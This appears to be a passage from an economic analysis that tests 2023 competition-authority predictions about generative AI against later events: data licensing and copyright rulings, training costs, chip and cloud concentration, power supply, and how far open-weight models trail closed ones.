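The claim that model collapse would keep synthetic data from being useful was wrong. AI-generated text spread across the web, as the CMA expected, and developers used synthetic data widely, but pre-training kept improving. The CMA had cautioned that the research was at an early stage and the risk uncertain. It is still unclear whether generated prose can replace human prose on a large scale. Patel and Han did not test this, but they consider it crucial because developers can re-filter the same web data only so many times.

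### Licences and the courts

Prices for existing data collections were already rising when the CMA wrote. Reddit, Stack Overflow and Twitter had announced new or higher charges for access to their data, and OpenAI had signed agreements with the Associated Press and the image library Shutterstock. Larger deals followed in 2024. Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

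How much training data AI developers have to license depends on copyright law. The CMA predicted that if courts sided with rights holders, the supply of training data might shrink or its price might rise, and owning data would become more valuable. More than three years later, courts have only partly settled the question.

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes two June 2025 decisions that depended closely on the facts of each case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books.

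Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Calling it a benchmark is misleading, because Anthropic's legal exposure came from how it had obtained the books. In the same case, the judge had accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which offered newcomers a cheap lawful route because a second-hand copy costs far less than $3,000.

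Rights holders did better in September 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

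The reach of the *Thomson Reuters* ruling is disputed. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) reads the ruling as a warning to makers of generative models. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. As of 5 November, Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the broader question as unsettled.

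Two European courts disagreed within a week. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, one of the disputes the CMA had named. Getty had dropped its claim about training because the training took place outside the UK, and the court held that the model itself was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images. On 11 November, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a society that collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated the memorisation as copying and held that the legal exception for text and data mining did not cover it.

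It is too early to judge the CMA's prediction about copyright. Rights holders have won important cases, but no ruling has established that AI developers generally need a licence to train on copyrighted work.

A general duty to license training data would probably burden newcomers more than established makers, because a flat fee for an archive is the same whether the buyer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The early makers also collected much of the web before its owners began to charge, and could pay the legal bills later, when they had revenue. The $1.5 billion settlement equals the total funding that the CMA listed for Anthropic as of August 2023, and is about 17 times what Stability AI had raised. A claim of that size would have put most of the start-ups on the CMA's list out of business.

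Some evidence points the other way. Most licences are non-exclusive, so a deal with one maker does not prevent a deal with another. The CMA itself doubted that particular companies would have an advantage in buying data, because start-ups were raising so much money. Small firms would also find fees tied to revenue easier to pay than a flat sum. For makers of frontier models, the cost of compute is probably a larger obstacle than the cost of data.

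Mills reads the appeals court's reasoning to mean that training is not fair use where a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If other courts applied this to generative AI, every licence a rich company signed would help to prove that such a market existed, which would weaken the fair use defence of any rival that had trained without paying. Established companies could therefore raise newcomers' costs without intending to.

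### Platforms, web indexes and the case that data was never a barrier

Some economists and lawyers thought the agencies' concern about data was mistaken from the start. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer, of the International Center for Law & Economics, argued in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024) that if huge stores of user data decided who won, firms like Google and Meta should have led in generative AI. OpenAI led instead. Satya Marar, in a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, questioned whether data was a barrier to entry.

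Events have mostly supported them for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed at the frontier without owning a long-established search engine or social network. In 2023, stakeholders had also told the CMA that many high-performing models had not needed a web index.

There were sensible reasons to expect a search index to help. Website owners rarely block a search engine's crawler, because they want to appear in its results, and an index helps separate useful pages from junk. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning raw web data to that standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. But the advantage in cleaning was temporary, because researchers began to publish well-filtered datasets that anyone could use.

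Search companies may still have an advantage in crawling websites. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, and according to Mills, they accuse the company of getting around technical protections. If the courts enforce such protections, a company with a search crawler that websites already allow will be better placed than a newcomer.

Chatbots can also use a search index to look up current information, a use that the CMA's argument about training data did not cover. Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing index in 2023, and in 2025 it closed the service through which most outside developers bought Bing results. These changes could hurt a small rival even if its training data were excellent.

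Using all private platform data would also postpone the exhaustion of training text by only about a year and a half, even though Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, several times the effective stock of web text. No single company controls all of this data, its quality is probably lower, and training on private messages would seriously violate privacy.

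The best reply to Manne and Auer is that OpenAI's success shows what an early entrant could do when most of the web could be collected for free. A firm that starts in 2026 faces paid archives, sites that block crawlers, and more lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic also had investors with search indexes (Microsoft and Google, respectively), though that alone does not show that either company trained on its investor's data. User feedback may be a separate advantage, even if access to web text is not a barrier.

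The reply is stronger on specialised fields than on the CMA's specific claim that a web index could become necessary, which *failed* for general-purpose models. FTC staff expected newcomers to have particular trouble in areas such as healthcare and finance, where the data needed for expertise is not widely available.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of the points decided in each case. Ross, a company building an AI legal search tool, asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then trained its tool on material derived from the summaries and lost in court. It had gone out of business by the time of the appeal.

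In this case, the owner of the data also sold the product that the newcomer wanted to compete with, so it had a strong reason to refuse access. The FTC staff should have worried most about this situation, which has little to do with a general shortage of text. However, the dispute began in 2020, so it supports their reasoning more than their foresight. Based on one case in one field, their claim about specialised data *partly held*.

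## Chips, cloud capacity and training costs

Companies building frontier models usually spend far more on compute than on data. In 2023, the CMA and FTC staff worried that only a few firms made the necessary chips and that demand was exceeding supply. They also expected new entrants to depend on a few cloud providers, and the CMA thought that firms without computing infrastructure might be shut out as models grew larger.

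### From model size to cost

Training a language model takes roughly this many arithmetic operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

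The CMA cited research in which a model with 70 billion parameters beat one four times its size because it had learned from more text. It trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Converting this to dollars requires a chip's speed and hourly price. Both can be estimated from Meta's LLaMA, which was nearly the same size as the 70-billion-parameter model (65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.5 × 10²³ operations). Its 2,048 chips ran for 21 days, or about 1.03 million chip-hours. Each chip did about 150 trillion useful operations a second, a little under half its advertised maximum. The CMA's cost estimate of $4 million works out at about $3.90 per chip-hour. At the same speed and price, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $4.3 million.

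Training costs rise faster than model size because a larger model also needs more data to make good use of its parameters. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens takes a hundred times the compute. Scaling up LLaMA this way would cost about $430 million at the same price per unit of compute.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to cost. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. The formula gives 8.6 × 10²³ operations, about 1.6 times as many as for LLaMA. The CMA gave its compute cost as $100 million, 25 times LLaMA's, so the two estimates must measure different things. Dividing $100 million by the 4,480 chips gives about $22,000 each, which looks like the price of buying the cluster. The LLaMA figure is closer to the price of renting a cluster for three weeks.

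### What frontier training costs now

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 900 times as many as LLaMA. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $490 million, based on rental prices of around $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. That is only about 120 times the cost estimate for LLaMA, because each operation had become much cheaper.

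The table sets the CMA's figures beside later ones. They cover different things, so the middle column matters as much as the last.

| Model or company | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Compute for the training run | About $4 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Development, as reported | Over $100 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Compute for the final training run | About $5.6 million |
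| Grok 4 (2025) | Compute for the training run | About $490 million |
| OpenAI, all of 2024 | Compute for research and training | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion |

On these figures, Grok 4 looks less than five times as expensive to train as GPT-4, but the GPT-4 figure may include more than one training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same method for both periods and finds that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

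Even these figures leave out most of the cost of building a frontier model. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and other research. A newcomer that could afford one large training run, but not the experiments and failed runs before it, would have to choose the right design without testing it first.

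Total compute spending has kept rising. In a single quarter, Anthropic spent more than six times as much on compute as the CMA's total for all the money the company had raised up to August 2023. The spending figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

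In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that if training costs kept growing at the same rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford them. One run may already have cost that much, but the leading companies have published too little about their recent models for outsiders to tell.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

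In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, seemed to show that none of this spending was necessary. It released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on its earlier model V3, whose technical report gave a training cost of about $5.6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

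DeepSeek calculated its figure for V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000, which adds little to the total. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

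The training formula suggests that DeepSeek's number is believable for what it covers. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its design sends each token through only a small part of the model, about 37 billion parameters. Only those count towards the arithmetic. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek used about six times LLaMA's compute for about 1.4 times the money. It used newer chips and did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which those chips process faster. The CMA had named sparse models and lower-precision arithmetic among the ways developers might cut costs, so it had allowed for this kind of progress.

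It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 than with the billions that American companies were spending each year, as many people did. Although OpenAI's total covered several models, DeepSeek's training was still far cheaper.

But DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek knew that this kind of reasoning model could work before it released its own. Epoch AI argues, in discussing OpenAI's budget, that if exploration accounts for most of the spending, a competitor that learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek also did a good deal of original engineering, and it would be unfair to call V3 a copy. The leading labs could also use DeepSeek's methods to get more out of their own, much larger clusters.

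The leaders did spend more afterward. Grok 4 appeared about six months after R1 and took roughly 150 times as much compute as V3. DeepSeek is good evidence that matching an existing frontier model had become cheap, but the cost of building the best model was rising, and there is little sign that DeepSeek reduced it.

DeepSeek is also an imperfect counterexample to the CMA's claim about infrastructure, because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China. A start-up with $5.6 million and no cluster could perhaps have paid for the final training run, but it could not have done the research that made the run succeed.

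### Nvidia and its biggest customers

Demand for Nvidia's products did not collapse, contrary to what some investors expected when they sold its shares. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was about 75%, meaning that its products cost about 25 cents to make for each dollar of sales. A company can rarely charge that much over cost if its customers have a good alternative.

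Some of the largest chip customers have been developing their own AI chips. The CMA listed several technology companies that were doing so in 2023, and their results have been mixed. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) became a large part of the world's supply. Amazon has also deployed its Trainium chips at large scale. A single campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Meta and Microsoft have their own designs too, but they produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

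Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak computing power. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google owned roughly a quarter of them, and Epoch AI finds that most of Google's were TPUs. If, for illustration, TPUs made up four million of Google's five million, Google's and Amazon's designs together supplied at least 4.5 million. Chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and everyone else would then account for at most about 78% of the world's AI compute.

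Nvidia's share was higher among chips that an ordinary buyer could order, because Google and Amazon mostly kept theirs in their own data centres. That has begun to change. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPUs, planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

The shortage of 2023 eased in 2024, when waiting times for the H100 fell sharply, according to respondents to the European Commission. Supply then tightened again, even though the world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and gives rapid buying of capacity by OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Demand on that scale is enough to explain the higher prices without any supplier holding chips back.

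The claim that chips would stay scarce and concentrated *partly held*. Nvidia's margin and the price rises of 2026 support it, while the growth of TPUs and Trainium counts against it. That growth helped newcomers less than it might seem, because the companies that broke Nvidia's near-monopoly, Google and Amazon, were two of the three largest cloud providers. A developer that wanted to depend less on Nvidia often had to depend more on one of them.

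### The handful of clouds

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have held almost the same combined share of business spending on cloud infrastructure since 2023. Their share was 61% in the third quarter of that year and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 61%, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%, according to Synergy figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Total quarterly spending on cloud infrastructure rose from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years.

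The three companies' market shares did become more equal between 2025 and 2026, as Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. Their combined contribution to the HHI, the sum of squared market shares, fell from 1,410 (29² + 20² + 13²) to 1,293 (26² + 19² + 16²).

These shares cover everything that companies do in the cloud, including running websites and storing payroll records. Ownership of AI chips is a better measure of who controls compute, and it became more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Unlike the other four, Meta uses most of its chips itself instead of renting them out.

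The hyperscalers' lead in chips is expensive to maintain. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI found that this spending took up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

The CMA paid little attention to specialist clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. It mentioned that some developers used smaller providers and named one, CoreWeave, in its footnotes. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reported that by the end of 2025 CoreWeave had grown from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had 2% of the whole cloud market, and SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had 3%.

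A share of two or three percent matters because 2% of that market was more than $3 billion a quarter, and a specialist cloud can devote nearly all of its capacity to AI. Specialist clouds also give model makers an alternative when they negotiate with a hyperscaler. How long that will last is uncertain. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

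The largest independent model makers still rent most of their compute from big clouds, but no longer rely on just one. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and it also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. In 2026 it also agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

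The prediction that newcomers would depend on a few cloud providers *held*. It was the easiest of these predictions to get right, because the agencies were mostly describing what developers already did. The number of providers grew slightly, and the strongest customers learned to make them compete for their business. FTC staff also warned that having so few providers raised the risk of anticompetitive practices, but judging that warning requires evidence of how the providers behaved, which market shares don't supply.

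### Using compute without owning it

A few companies own most of the chips, but other companies sometimes use them to build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
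| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, almost entirely |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, almost entirely |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly parent company |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The ranges around these estimates are wide, and Google DeepMind may well have used more computing power than OpenAI. Still, OpenAI was in the same range as DeepMind, even though OpenAI owned very little hardware and Google owned the most of any company. Google had to divide its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and services such as recommendations, while OpenAI could devote everything it rented to its own models.

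The CMA predicted that growing models would restrict development to firms that "already have access" to infrastructure. The conditions for this prediction largely came about. Training compute grew enormously, and customers paid heavily for frontier performance. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Better data and new training methods mattered as well as size, but one of those methods, reinforcement learning, also uses a great deal of compute.

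The part about already having access is harder to defend. At the end of 2023, OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100-equivalents, only 6% of what it used two years later. Its existing infrastructure mattered much less than its ability to keep getting more. xAI is an even clearer case, since it was founded in 2023 with no data centres and completed the largest training run on record two years later. It was not a typical newcomer, because Musk could raise billions of dollars for it, but it needed money rather than existing infrastructure, and it could quickly turn that money into infrastructure.

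The CMA's claim about larger models therefore *partly held*. The growing cost of compute did make the frontier very hard to enter, but the CMA was wrong to suggest that a firm had to start out with infrastructure, because investors and cloud providers supplied it to the few developers they believed in. FTC staff had described the barrier simply as a high cost of entry, which fits these events better, although they expected it to favour "a small number of incumbents".

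Everyone else also had more compute available than one might expect from the leaders' budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Other model makers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for tasks like recommending videos used the rest.

That room could disappear quickly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

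20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, not a forecast, and the two companies would need extraordinary revenue to pay for that growth. But in such a market, smaller developers could struggle to rent enough chips even if no cloud provider refused to deal with them.

### Electricity

In 2023, neither agency considered that electricity might limit who could build large models. FTC staff didn't mention it, and the CMA mentioned energy only in passing, when it noted that developers who used a French public supercomputer could see all their energy costs.

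AI data centres needed much less power in the early 2020s. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic's Indiana campus, which Amazon built, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion.

The price of electricity is not the main difficulty, because energy makes up little of the cost of developing a frontier model, only 2 to 6% according to Epoch AI's 2024 study of training costs. Training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours. That much electricity would cost about $25 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $62 million at 20 cents, both small amounts compared with the estimated $490 million cost of training the model.

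The harder problem is getting enough power to one place on time. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts may need new transmission lines, substations or power plants, which can take years to approve and build. Installing chips is much faster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, and by the end of that year it was down to weeks. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was no longer short of chips but of powered buildings to plug them into. xAI brought in gas turbines to run its Memphis site rather than wait for the grid.

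Slow grid connections favour companies that already hold well-connected sites, which gives the CMA's argument about existing infrastructure some support that the CMA did not anticipate. A newcomer can raise money in weeks and rent chips in months, but it can't easily buy an earlier place in the queue for a grid connection. It can still rent space from a company that already has a connection, as Anthropic did in Memphis. Nadella's complaint also suggests that a lack of power was holding back even Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, and there is no good evidence yet that it has held back newcomers more.

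## Open-weight models and the gap to closed ones

A company that can't afford to pre-train a frontier model can build on one that someone else has released. FTC staff therefore expected that how much of a barrier compute would be would depend partly on how good public models were compared with private ones. If anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best, most companies wouldn't need a large cluster.

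The CMA was unsure that developers would keep releasing open models. It thought closed models might outperform open ones "in the longer-term", and it saw "some uncertainty" about who would fund the pre-training of open models. One prominent contributor had already indicated that it would stop developing them. The CMA also shared FTC staff's worry that firms would go "open first, closed later". It was more hopeful about competition below the frontier, where it thought open models could put competitive pressure on closed ones without matching them.

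The Google engineer who wrote the "no moat" memo, leaked in May 2023, was far more confident. A moat is business slang for an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The engineer argued that open models were closing the quality gap very quickly, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

### How an open-weight model competes

Once a company publishes a model's weights, any firm with enough chips can, if the licence allows, run the model and sell access to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server rents for $16 an hour and produces 8 million tokens in that time. Running the model then costs $2 per million tokens. A host that charges $6 will lose customers to one that charges $4, and the price will tend to fall until it is a little above $2.

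None of that $2 pays for training. Suppose a maker spends $1 billion on research and training, and its model sells for six months before a better one replaces it. If customers buy 1 trillion tokens a day, the maker has to earn about $5.60 per million tokens above running costs to recover that money. At 20 trillion a day, it needs only about 28 cents. The higher volume is realistic for a leading company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March 2026. So the maker of a closed model can cover its training costs with a small markup if it has enough customers, while the maker of an open model may earn nothing from most of the people who use it.

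Open models have often been much cheaper to use than closed ones. A January 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* found that DeepSeek's R1 was 30 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1. But the best open model is not always cheap. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), this was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 4 November, so for 12 days no outside host could run the model and undercut its price.

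Most companies also can't host a model of that size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes, and storing them alone would require 38 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Smaller open models are much easier to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

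Followers can catch up mainly by fine-tuning an existing open model, as the researchers behind Vicuna did with LLaMA, or by distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The CMA described distillation as a way to make a model smaller, and cited a report that Google had used it to fit a version of its PaLM model on a phone. A rival can also use distillation to copy skills from a closed model, because it requires only the model's answers, not its parameters. In 2023, OpenAI's terms of use and Meta's licence for Llama 2 both restricted such copying, but these terms are probably hard to enforce against a developer in another country.

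Both methods depend on somebody else having paid for a good model first, but the follower's own cost can be low, and DeepSeek is not the only example. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about 1/86 of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, yet the two models scored almost the same on Epoch's capability index (148 and 147). At Grok 4's price per operation, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost less than $6 million. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 took far less computation to train.

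### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers usually express the gap as a delay. They take an open model's score on some test and look up when a closed model first scored as high:

lag = t_open − t_closed(s)

Here s is the open model's score, t_open is the day its weights became public, and t_closed(s) is the first day a publicly available closed model scored s or more.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights and 93 days before 3 December 2026, so on that date the best open model was about three months behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months (177 days) behind.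 The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed. The lag rises by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. An estimate made just after a major open release will therefore show a much shorter lag than one made just before it.

The choice of test matters even more. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In the underlying scores, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 had 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

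Two government bodies had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks, and as well as a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that it was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

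Open models also look better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues point out this problem in their own work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen set of benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

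All these methods measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, although its maker may have had it for months. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The technical gap between laboratories is therefore longer than the published lag. But the release date is the right starting point for questions about competition, because customers can only choose between models that are on sale.

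The table gives earlier estimates, from Epoch AI, AISI, and Interconnects, a newsletter on open models that Lambert writes.

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability index, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same index, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Overall judgement after Kimi K3 | 3–5 months, down from a debated 6–9 |
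| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The record before 2025 is more erratic. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that also uses Artificial Analysis scores, shows the gap peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 within a month, and Raschka puts that model's lag at only 130 days, or about four months. The two sources use different indexes, but a single release can evidently shorten the gap by months.

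Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the first era, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 17 months after OpenAI released it. In the second, an open model matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, which began in late 2025, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

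Three data points are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the researchers chose where each era began. They also tested a second closed model for the latest era, GPT-5.2, and open models took six months to match it, well short of a halving. Raschka's figures for individual releases don't show a steady decline either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated within a range of a few months better than one that is disappearing.

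Even if open models stay three months behind closed ones, the difference in ability grows when closed models start improving faster. Between Epoch AI's two estimates, the average gap widened slightly in months and also in index points, from about 7 points to 8.

The possibility that open models would stop being competitive did not come true. More than three years after the CMA's report, the best open model was roughly three months behind the best closed one on general tests. The CMA also made the milder suggestion that closed models might outperform open ones in the longer term. This held, but it deserves little credit because closed models were already ahead when the agency wrote it.

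### Who pays for pre-training

The CMA named Meta and OpenAI as companies whose releases could affect the future of open models. Most of the leading open models came from China instead. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi all released models close behind the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's latest models among those that Kimi overtook in October.

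These companies have different sources of money. A hedge fund owns DeepSeek, Xiaomi has a large hardware business, and Moonshot is a start-up. The CMA had suggested that open developers might attract investors by selling software that made their models easier to use. Moonshot instead sells access to its models, while also giving away the weights.

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that releasing the weights could spread Kimi K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. A company short of chips can't serve many customers anyway, so it loses less by letting other firms host its model, and it gains a reputation and developers who know its products. Moonshot also delays releasing the weights of each model, which gives it some sales before other hosts can compete. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July, according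 to Interconnects, and followed nearly the same timetable in the autumn. Its second flagship from the same pre-training, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with further training.

Chip and cloud companies have another motive for releasing free models, because people who download them usually rent or buy chips to run them. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business in China, has released many open models in its Qwen series. Nvidia also publishes open models, and its deal to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, serves the same interest. Google's open Gemma models are much smaller than its closed Gemini ones.

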